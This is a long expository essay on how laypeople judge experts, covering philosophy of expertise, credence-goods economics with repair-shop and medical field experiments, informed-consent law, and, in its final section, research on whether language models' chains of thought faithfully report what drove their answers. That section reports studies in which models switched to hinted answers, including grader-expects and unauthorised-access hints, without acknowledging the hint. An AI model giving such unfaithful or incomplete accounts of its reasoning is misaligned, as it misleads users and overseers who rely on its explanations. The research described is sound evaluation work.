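In *Experts*, a later essay, Grundmann gives arguments almost no weight. A quack can raise and answer objections as readily as a real expert, and if only *good* objections count, the novice cannot tell which those are. Grundmann's example is a German talk show from January 2019, in which two professors argued about whether nitrogen oxides from traffic do harm at levels near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist who ran a hospital, was quick-witted and appealed to common sense. He had argued that if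 such levels were toxic, regular smokers would die within months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and countless studies. According to Grundmann, viewers could have found out on Wikipedia that the epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides and had the great majority of relevant scientists on his side, while Köhler had never worked on the subject.

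Grundmann's case shows how little a viewer can learn from a debate alone, but he chose it to make his point, so it doesn't show how often the smoother speaker is the lesser expert. An argument may still help a novice who uses it to question the other side. A driver can tell one mechanic what the other said about the brake pads, and if the mechanic has no answer at all, the driver has learned something he could not have learned from a polished speech.

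### When agreement counts

Agreement among experts seems to be better evidence, because a novice can count how many experts agree without understanding the subject, but Goldman shows that a second opinion sometimes adds nothing to the first. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. The same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all got it from the same source.

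Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to work out when a second opinion does add something. If expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees, the likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is:

> P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false) × P(Y agrees with X | true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | false)

The first division gives the value of X's opinion alone, and the second gives what Y adds. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second division equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman notes that this can happen even when Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time.

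Suppose that a diagnosis has an even chance of being right before anyone examines the patient. The first doctor would make it in 80% of cases where it is right and 20% where it is wrong. Her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 80%. A second doctor then agrees with her:

| How the second doctor works | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Combined ratio | Probability that the diagnosis is right |
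|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the patient without knowing the first diagnosis | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |
| Reads the first doctor's notes and checks them | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Reads the notes and usually goes along with them | 90% | 90% | 4 | 80% |

The second doctor in the middle row knows the first diagnosis, but her agreement still adds evidence because she catches some of the mistakes. Goldman likewise accepts that an expert's opinion can have independent value if she reaches it without relying on the other expert at all, or if she considers the other's reasons critically before accepting them. The patient hears the same "I agree" in every row, so it would help him to ask the second doctor how she reached her view.

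The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice can assume experts are independent until he learns otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. He therefore doesn't think a novice should simply side with the majority when experts are fairly evenly split, since the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent. He says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, that would not be a reason to believe them.

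Grundmann thinks that agreement is the best sign available, because it exists in every discipline and experts usually do judge independently enough. But he sees a circularity, since only agreement among experts counts and the novice must therefore already know who the experts are. In his own example, Köhler's paper had 113 co-signers, most of them doctors, and a viewer who counted signatures might well have sided with Köhler. The count would favour the epidemiologist only if the viewer knew that treating lungs and studying the effects of nitrogen oxides are different specialities.

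### Credentials and appraisals

One way out of this circle is to ask people who can judge experts, whom Goldman calls *meta-experts*. For example, a patient can ask a family doctor which cardiologist is best. Degrees and licences help in a similar way, because examiners give them to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement. This limits their value, because a certificate shows only that the teachers were satisfied, and astrologers can train and certify other astrologers.

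A genuine credential can also mislead a layperson about the question at hand. Both men on the German talk show were professors. Grundmann adds that credentials mostly reflect past achievement, and mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

Sometimes the doubt extends to a whole profession. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have far less expertise than their credentials suggest. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and denies that expert judgements under uncertainty are reliable enough to count as evidence. He cites experiments in which doctors, like patients, judged a treatment differently depending on whether the researchers described it as a gain or a loss. In another experiment, criminal law experts tended to stay too close to an initial number, a bias called anchoring,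 and were very confident in their judgements.

These experiments don't support such a broad conclusion. A doctor can share a patient's bias and still be far better at recognising appendicitis. The studies Mizrahi discussed in earlier work are more troubling, because experts in those studies often did no better than novices at tasks such as forecasting and diagnosis. They give a layperson reason to ask whether people with a given credential do well on this kind of question, since the credential alone doesn't show that they do.

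As a modest starting point, Grundmann proposes that laypeople treat membership of the scientific community as a minimal sign of expertise, and agreement within it as a sign of the best available judgement. This is reasonable because laypeople can know that scientific institutions, when they work properly, admit trained people, reward criticism and let rival views compete. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that the institutions have stopped working, as in Soviet biology under Lysenko. This approach is less helpful to a patient choosing between two qualified doctors, or to a driver choosing between two garages.

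### Interests and biases

A layperson can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman thinks that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other. An interest can also distort an honest opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by drug companies, 5% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations.

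A reader who knows that only 5% of company-sponsored analyses reach unfavourable conclusions learns little from another one that doesn't. But the gap doesn't prove that those analyses were wrong, since companies may choose to sponsor work on their most promising drugs.

Checking for bias can only give a layperson reason to trust an expert less. Grundmann points out that non-experts can also be honest and impartial, so a lack of bias is no sign of expertise. The check also doesn't help a layperson choose between two experts who both have something to gain, such as rival mechanics who each want the job. Goldman worries most about a bias that runs through a whole field, for example when researchers exaggerate their findings to outsiders to win funding. A layperson can hardly detect such a bias, and it also makes agreement within the field weaker evidence.

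### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's past successes may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check some of these successes without being experts themselves, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can judge later (exoteric). In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can recognise this without acquiring any of it.

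Repairs work similarly. A driver who has no idea what would make his car start can still check the repair by turning the key. A success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers. Goldman adds that novices can build on a few such cases. If an expert has proved herself, the people she trained and others she recommends are probably competent too, so a track record can also give a novice grounds for trusting credentials and agreement among experts.

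But many expert judgements never become checkable in this way. Grundmann notes that historians, mathematicians and philosophers mostly don't make predictions, and that scientists confirm many predictions in laboratories, with results outsiders cannot understand. Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in a dispute, and that a juror cannot look them up.

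Even a visible success may not show that the expert was right. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The driver could ask how often other mechanics recommend new pads, but their customers may drive differently. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning a large sample of drivers to mechanics. Similarly, Goldman says that a treatment is shown to be effective when the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do, but a single patient cannot make that comparison for a headache that might have faded anyway.

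### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Levy's main objection, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, covers all five sources. He agrees that they are the right things to look for and that people already use them. But in a lasting dispute, he argues, only someone with expertise can apply them well:

- **Arguments.** Well-prepared debaters will outshine real experts who have no skill in debate.
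- **Agreement.** Climate sceptics can accept that most scientists disagree with them and put it down to groupthink. All scientists rely on each other to some extent, and it takes inside knowledge of a field to say how much is too much.
- **Credentials.** Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his support to the campaign against climate science.
- **Interests.** Each side accuses the other of following the money, and many honest scientists do depend on grants for their salaries.
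- **Track records.** Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, so a novice can hardly judge who was right about the effects of lockdowns.

Levy compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who judges a question outside her own field. A virologist, for example, is usually not competent to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If we should doubt her judgement on that question, we should doubt a novice's even more.

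According to Levy, people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a person with a university degree. Someone who trusts an unreliable organisation will likewise trust people with its credentials, and may check those credentials just as carefully. Neither can tell by applying the criteria whose initial trust was better placed.

This is convincing for the disputes Levy has in mind, where capable people work hard to imitate the signs of expertise, but much less so for ordinary choices. Suppose a car's fault came back twice after one garage repaired it, and went away for good after another did. Nobody has tampered with this record, and the driver can understand it without knowing about engines. Levy himself accepts that a record of repairs helps people choose between mechanics. The example also counts against his claim that people use the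 criteria only to extend trust, because a driver can see that his car starts without relying on any institution to tell him.

Choosing between experts requires less certainty than deciding which one is right. Goldman asks only whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than the other. If a driver has to use one of two garages, a clue that raises the chance of picking the better one from 50% to 60% is worth using, though it comes nowhere near settling which mechanic is right.

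Still, Levy's objection applies to some everyday advice. When a mechanic recommends replacing brake pads, or a doctor prescribes a pill to prevent a stroke, the customer or patient can't tell from what happens afterwards whether the advice was needed. They have to rely on the expert's credentials and interests and on whether other experts agree, which means trusting the institutions behind them.

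The criteria mostly fail to answer general scepticism. A sceptic wants the novice to justify trusting experts without relying on trust he already has. The novice can do that only with track records he has seen for himself, and these cover too few questions. Goldman never claimed much more. He said that track records provide no algorithm for choosing between experts, and called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

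Levy doubts that teaching people to apply the criteria more carefully would help much, and would prefer to make the signs of expertise more reliable. He points out that as societies grew and buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, regulation and trade associations developed in its place. Patients and motorists already depend on such institutions when they cannot judge an expert themselves.

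## A doctor's diagnosis and a mechanic's estimate compared

Doctors and mechanics often sell the treatments or repairs they recommend. A mechanic who says that an engine needs replacing, for example, usually hopes to do the job. Customers therefore have to judge both whether an expert knows the right answer and whether she gains from giving a particular one. Economists have worked out when such experts will treat customers properly. In some of these cases, they do so even though the reasons they give are false.

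### Three ways to cheat a customer

A *credence good* is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to a simple case. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment fixes both. The expert finds out which problem it is and can then fail the customer in three ways:

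- **Undertreatment:** she gives the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one.
- **Overtreatment:** she gives the expensive treatment when the cheap one would have been enough.
- **Overcharging:** she gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, a car that won't run needs either oil or a new engine:

| | The car needs oil | The car needs a new engine |
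|---|---|---|
| **The mechanic adds oil** | It runs | It doesn't run |
| **The mechanic fits a new engine** | It runs | It runs |

The customer drives away satisfied in three of the four cases and discovers a mistake only if the car needed an engine and got oil. In Goldman's account of track records, a driver checks a repair by turning the key. That test therefore detects undertreatment but not overtreatment. It also doesn't detect overcharging if the driver can't see what the mechanic did.

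### The part in the trunk

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the everyday advice that if a mechanic says he has to replace a part, you should ask him to put the old one in the trunk of your car. He then can't easily charge for a replacement he never made. Economists call this *verifiability*, meaning that the customer can observe and prove which treatment he received. Verifiability rules out overcharging but not overtreatment, because the old part may not have needed replacing. A customer who can recognise a worn part might discover this too.

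*Liability* makes the expert answerable for leaving the problem unsolved, which rules out undertreatment. For example, a garage that gets paid only if the car runs can't profit from adding oil to a car that needs a new engine. But if the customer can't see the work, the garage can add oil to a car that needs only oil and charge for an engine. It then has no reason to overtreat him by fitting an engine he doesn't need, since just billing for one is cheaper.

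| Safeguard | Rules out | Remaining temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability only | Overcharging | Undertreatment or overtreatment |
| Liability only | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
| Both | Undertreatment and overcharging | Overtreatment |

Neither safeguard requires the customer to understand engines. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that, under certain conditions, prices can take care of the remaining temptations.

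### The market in numbers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) restates the version of this market that economists commonly use in experiments. The customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it is worth 10 to him. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem. The expensive treatment costs her 6 and solves either. She posts a whole-number price for each treatment in advance, and a customer who comes to her must accept her recommendation. A customer who stays away gets 1.6. Four experts compete for four customers, and they deal with each other only once, so nobody has a reputation to protect.

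Without safeguards, the expert can give either treatment and charge either price. If she charges her higher price, say 7, she makes 1 from the expensive treatment and 5 from the cheap one. The cheap treatment saves her 4 at any price, so an expert who cares only about money will give it whatever she finds.

The customer can work this out too. He expects to pay the higher price, *p*, and to have his problem solved only if it is small:

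> expected gain = ½ × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*

At a price of 3 he expects to gain 2, more than the 1.6 he gets by staying away, so he goes to the expert. At a price of 4 he expects to gain only 1, so he stays away. Competition brings the price down to 3, where the expert makes 1 on each customer.

Customers still come, but those with a big problem pay for a treatment that doesn't work. The four customers and four experts can expect to earn 12 in total. With the right treatment they would earn 24, because solving a small problem produces a net gain of 8 and solving a big one produces 4.

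**Verifiability.** The expert now has to charge the price of the treatment she actually gives. A customer can then predict what she will do from her price list, by comparing how much she makes on each treatment:

| Price of cheap / expensive treatment | Expert's profit on each | What she gives | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 8 | 1 / 2 | Always the expensive one | 2 |
| 4 / 7 | 2 / 1 | Always the cheap one | 1 |
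| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | The one he needs | 5 |

The last row assumes that an expert who makes the same profit either way will be honest. Customers prefer her, so the other experts have to match her prices or lose customers.

**Liability.** The expert now has to solve the problem, but the customer can't see how she does it, so she tells everyone the problem is big and charges the higher price. Competition brings this price down to 5. Her treatments cost 4 on average, so she makes an average of 1, and each customer gains 5.

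Customers do equally well under either safeguard, and everyone gets a treatment that works. But under liability, half of them receive a false diagnosis. A driver whose car needed only oil is told that it needed a new engine, and pays the same as everyone else. He can reasonably go to this garage even if he knows its explanations are worthless, because his confidence comes from the liability rule and the price.

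Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that an expert's superior knowledge isn't enough to explain cheating. To reach this result, they assume, among other things, that all customers are alike. If customers differ, an expert with little competition may give some a careful diagnosis and sell the rest the expensive treatment whether or not they need it.

People don't behave quite as the model predicts. Erlei, who is mainly interested in markets where AI systems act as the experts, also ran the experiment with people as both experts and customers. Without safeguards, these markets did better than predicted, because some experts were honest and customers were willing to trust them. Liability improved the results further, but verifiability didn't. One likely reason is that verifiability works only if experts set the right prices and customers draw the right conclusions from them, while liability depends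 much less on either.

### Why both safeguards are weaker in practice

The advice about the trunk works only if the customer can tell that the part came from his car and is the one on the bill, and many drivers couldn't tell an oil filter from an air filter. Liability is also hard to apply to repairs because, as Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a badly repaired car may run for a few weeks before it breaks down. A longer guarantee would cover this, but it would also make the garage pay for unrelated faults and damage caused by drivers' neglect.

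Both safeguards are even weaker in medicine. A patient can't watch his own operation under anaesthetic, and he can hardly check what is in an infusion. A failed treatment doesn't prove that the doctor undertreated him, because many illnesses have no reliable cure. Sometimes only the patient knows whether the treatment worked. If he says his headache is still there and the doctor says it has gone, a court has no good way to find out who is right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think that professional ethics can partly replace liability for individual doctors, but not for for-profit institutions.

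Another solution is to separate the advice from the sale. In many countries, doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them, so the doctor makes nothing on the prescription. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a study of Japan, where doctors may sell drugs themselves. These doctors tended to prescribe drugs with higher mark-ups, even after the researcher allowed for medical need and effectiveness. A driver can also get a diagnosis from one garage and the repair from another. But this is wasteful if the mechanic has to take the gearbox apart to find the fault, since he might as well fix it while it is open, and the same is true of much surgery.

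### What a licence does and doesn't show

Doctors need years of training and a licence, while in many places almost anyone can open a repair shop. In *Reveal it or Conceal it*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) expect incompetence and careless diagnosis to be worse in trades that are easy to enter.

Undercover tests of repair shops have found many missed faults and unnecessary repair recommendations. Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, took a test car to garages, said it had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection. The car had a disconnected battery cable and was low on coolant, which can ruin an engine. Of 40 garages, 27 told him about the cable and only 11 mentioned the coolant. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need, such as a new battery or starter motor.

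The 13 garages that didn't report the cable were probably not trying to cheat him, since they had little to gain by leaving the car unreliable. Recommendations for needless starter motors, which cost the customer money, are harder to interpret because the mechanic may be dishonest or may have guessed wrong.

A licence should reduce incompetence, but it doesn't stop an expert from profiting by doing unnecessary work. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) had an undercover patient visit qualified dentists about a standard problem that took no special skill to diagnose. According to *Credence Goods*, lecture slides by the economist Schwarz, the dentists recommended too much treatment in 28% of cases. The study of mechanics used quite a different test, so the results don't show that dentists are less honest than mechanics.

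### What the expert stands to gain

Fees seem to affect medical decisions too. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite American research in which the share of births by caesarean section varied with how much more doctors earned from them, although the pay difference was unrelated to medical need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can question them, but doctors' families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so the comparison is only suggestive.

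Rasch and Waibel found that German garages had a stronger incentive to overcharge when they were in financial trouble or cared little about their reputation, and a weaker one when they were competent or faced more competition. Drivers usually can't check a garage's accounts, though they can see how many competitors it has in town.

Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a field experiment with taxis in Athens that tested more directly whether experts exploit customers' ignorance. Three undercover passengers took the same route at almost the same time. One acted as a local, another as a Greek who didn't know the city, and the third as a foreigner. Across 348 rides, drivers took longer detours with the foreigners and the non-local Greeks than with the locals. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek passengers on 6%, presumably because they expected foreigners not to know the tariff.

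Even so, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare for the route, although their drivers would have kept any extra money and were unlikely to see them again. Most of these drivers therefore don't fit the model's purely selfish expert. This makes it worthwhile to choose the right expert, but a passenger can't tell from a driver's explanation of the route which kind of driver he has.

### The price of a wrong guess

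Many customers look up the problem before they see an expert. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps. They slightly loosened the memory modules in laptops that otherwise worked perfectly, so the laptops showed a black screen and beeped when switched on. A website gave two possible causes for the beeps, a problem with the memory or with the main board. A repair shop could easily see the real fault and fix it without new parts.

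The researchers emailed German repair shops to describe the symptoms, and in most cases added either a guess or a price limit. These are the average prices at the 117 shops that provided a service:

| What the customer added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €45 |
| Call me if it will cost more than €50 | €47 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €67, or €85 with one bill of €450 |
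| Call me if it will cost more than €200 | €87 |

The differences between the first three prices could easily be due to chance, but the wrong guess and the high limit clearly raised the price. They also made shops more likely to claim to have done unrelated work, which happened in 10 of 46 cases, compared with 5 of 71 in the other groups. Honest confusion doesn't seem to explain this, because 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said that a wrong guess probably or certainly would not make the repair take longer.

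Like the chatbot user who suggested that his headache was caused by stress, the customer with the beeping laptop offers a guess that can influence the answer. The chatbot in that example has nothing to sell, but a repair shop can make money by going along with a customer's mistake. Customers can't reveal only their correct guesses, because they don't know which ones are correct. They do better to describe only the symptoms, at least when the fault is as simple as this one.

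### Second opinions

Telling an expert that someone else has looked at the problem shows that her advice can be checked, but it can also raise the price. Bindra and colleagues tested this at 103 German computer shops, using a fault that was harder to diagnose. Their test customers either said nothing about another shop, said that one had found a hardware problem, or said that one had called the computer irreparable. The average price of a successful repair was €189 when they said nothing, €212 when they mentioned a hardware problem, and €242 when they said the computer had been called irreparable. About three-quarters of the shops fixed the computer, and mentioning another opinion made no significant difference to this.

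Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on his second visit to accept whatever it recommends, because a third visit would take more time and money. The dentists in Gottschalk and colleagues' study recommended slightly less overtreatment when the patient said that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for other dentists' advice, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

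A second opinion can still help if the customer keeps it to himself. Bindra and colleagues used their results to simulate three strategies, counting the fees for diagnosis and the €750 cost of replacing a computer that a shop had written off:

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Visit one shop and follow its advice | €277 |
| Visit one shop, mention another opinion and follow its advice | €347 |
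| Visit two shops, tell neither about the other and take the cheaper offer | €223 |

Cheaper quotes account for only part of the saving. A single shop recommended replacing the computer about 12% of the time. If two shops judge independently, both will recommend replacement only about 1.5% of the time, so the customer is much less likely to throw away a computer he could have repaired. Goldman values this kind of independent agreement, although here disagreement between the shops is just as useful. The simulation doesn't include the time and trouble of visiting two shops.

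Patients can't copy this strategy exactly, because a second doctor may need the first doctor's test results, and repeating a scan or a biopsy costs money and can do harm. But a patient could share the results without sharing the first doctor's conclusion. That would keep the two opinions more independent, though none of these experiments tested it in medicine.

### What customers reward

Experts have a reason to treat customers well if dissatisfied ones don't return. But Schneider found that garages served customers no better when they could expect repeat business. One explanation is that customers won't go elsewhere because of unnecessary work if they can't recognise it.

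Customers may reward experts for giving them the result they want, even if it is inaccurate. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts* (Hubbard, 2001), a study of vehicle emissions tests in California, motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. They wanted a pass, so a strict and accurate inspector risked losing business to a lenient one. A patient who wants antibiotics for a cold may put similar pressure on a doctor.

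Online ratings were still useful for finding a cheaper repair. Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with loose memory modules to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with ratings above the median charged €43 on average, and those below it charged €60 for the same repair. The reviewers couldn't have known a fair price for their own repairs. They based their ratings mostly on things they could judge, especially whether the staff were friendly and whether the repair worked.

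This gives some support to the father in the NIST story, who trusted his oncologist partly for his bedside manner. At these shops, the qualities customers could see seem to have gone along with honest pricing, which they couldn't see. But the evidence is limited to one simple repair, and its value depends on the reviews being genuine. Among reviews Yelp had marked as less reliable, more positive ratings went with higher prices. Ratings of doctors may also be less informative, since patients often get better anyway.

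### What the law requires experts to explain

A driver who pays for a needless repair loses money, but even a ruined car can be replaced. Needless surgery or chemotherapy can do permanent damage, even if an insurer pays for it. It makes sense, then, that the law requires a fuller explanation from doctors than from mechanics.

Doctors generally need a patient's *informed consent*, which is agreement to the treatment after learning what the patient needs to know to decide. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, because she thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small and that women who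 heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks in the treatment they recommend, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that a doctor doesn't meet this duty by overwhelming the patient with technical information or getting a signature on a form.

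The rules for mechanics are mainly about money and parts. *Public and Private Coordination Needed*, a report to the US Senate by the government's audit office (GAO), listed faulty repairs, unnecessary repairs and unexpected costs as the most common complaints about garages. California's Automotive Repair Act deals most directly with unexpected costs. A garage must give the customer a written estimate and get authorisation before it starts work, and must ask again before it goes over the estimate. The garage must also return the parts it replaces if the customer asks when placing the order, except for items such as very large parts and those it has to send back under a warranty.

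These duties concern the facts of the case, not how the expert reached her conclusion. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation because she has a gap in her schedule, and a mechanic recommends new brake pads because business is slow. If the surgeon explains the risks and alternatives accurately, she has told the patient what *Montgomery* requires. If the mechanic gives an accurate estimate and hands back the old pads, he has met these parts of the California act. Either might still be breaking another rule, such as the one against negligent treatment, but neither has to give the real reason for the recommendation. A doctor who describes her reasoning honestly but leaves out a serious risk, however, has failed in her duty.

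The law comes closer to the expert's own reasons when it deals with conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had research and financial interests in his patient's cells that the patient didn't know about. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose personal interests that may affect his medical judgement. He has to reveal only that the interest exists, not whether it changed his mind, which he may not know.

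This approach is practical because another doctor can check whether a risk is really 9%, and another mechanic can measure a brake pad, but nobody can inspect what either expert was thinking. The facts are also usually more useful to the person who has to decide. Montgomery's obstetrician said nothing about the risk because she sincerely didn't think caesareans were generally in women's interests. Montgomery might have disagreed, and to do so she needed to know the risk and that she could choose a caesarean, but not what the doctor was thinking.

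## What it means for an AI's stated reasons to be faithful

Researchers can test a language model's stated reasons far more directly than a surgeon's. They can send the model a question thirty times, remove a sentence, send it thirty times more and compare the answers. They can also trace part of the calculation behind an answer. People too are often wrong about why they decided something, but researchers can't erase a surgeon's memory of a patient and show her the same case with one fact changed to find out what drove her recommendation.

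### A claim about causes

"It's tension, because you have no fever", taken as a report, claims that the lack of fever made a difference to the answer. The explanation is faithful if that claim about cause and effect is true. It can fail in two ways:

- **Falsehood:** it names a factor that had no influence.
- **Omission:** it leaves out a factor that did.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) prompt a model to reason faithfully by telling it to include only what represents its true reasoning and to leave out nothing that was causally important.

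Omissions are harder to notice, because every sentence in the explanation can be true. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan because of the applicant's low income and her postcode, but the refusal letter mentions only her income. She can check the figure, find it correct, and never learn about the postcode.

But a simplified account, like the neuroscience professor's outline for undergraduates, can still be faithful if it keeps the details that decided the outcome. A workable test for such a detail is whether changing it would have changed the outcome. "Your income is too low" is a fair summary of the lender's decision, even without the formula, if a higher income would have secured the loan and a different postcode wouldn't. The same summary is seriously misleading if the applicant would have got the loan by living two streets away.

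### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for omissions by planting a cause in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put the right answer first in every example question they showed the models. The models then chose wrong answers more often on new questions, and their explanations justified those answers without mentioning the pattern.

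Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in is plausible. When option B is "plausible", the model picks B, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", with the explanation that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, and only comparing them suggests that the option's position determined the answer.

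Those models came before the current kind, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two early examples of the newer kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated their design on twelve models, including one of the original two, using four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
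2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moved to that option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Someone who read all of the reasoning would therefore usually not have learned what changed the answer. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not take length as a sign of completeness.

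The models Young tested did better on average. They were all open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

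These rates depend heavily on who does the counting. For the main figures, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also used a search for telltale phrases, with a panel of three models to judge the chains in which the search found nothing. That method put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the two disagreed much more about particular hints:

| The hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
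|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor probably arises because the phrase search counts any chain of thought that mentions him, even one that argues for his answer on other grounds and never acknowledges that his opinion made the difference. A reader of such a chain would know that the opinion was there but would think it was a side issue.

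The wording of the hints also matters. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues'. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Neither number is a definitive measure of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness, but both experiments show that a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, and that this isn't rare.

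Most people who use a chatbot read the answer and at best a summary of the working, so they can miss a mention of the hint that appears only in the full chain of thought. Young used keywords to count mentions of the hint in both the chains of thought and the final answers, so his figures are approximate. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the answers may have left out the hint simply because the prompt asked for one of four options, which can take very few words.

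*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because better models won't follow the hints. That may turn out to be right, but the models Young tested still switched to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of attempts, depending on the model.

### Changing a stated reason

To check an explanation for falsehoods, researchers change a factor it names, rather than adding a factor and looking for it in the explanation. According to the rule in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a statement in the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer if you can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer.

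*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used changes of this kind to find what causes models' mistakes in ordinary use. Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the model said the function returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The programmer had named the two inputs "max" and "min", and these names misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which makes no difference to what the program does, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies instead of 26. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

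Few people would have guessed either cause from the reply. Karvonen and colleagues describe their own explanations as often compelling but probably incomplete or partly wrong in many cases, and they treat only the measured effect of each change as established.

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. As Agarwal and colleagues describe, Lanham and colleagues (2023) either cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let it continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the missing or corrupted steps, which would make the written reasoning at best a partial explanation of the answer.

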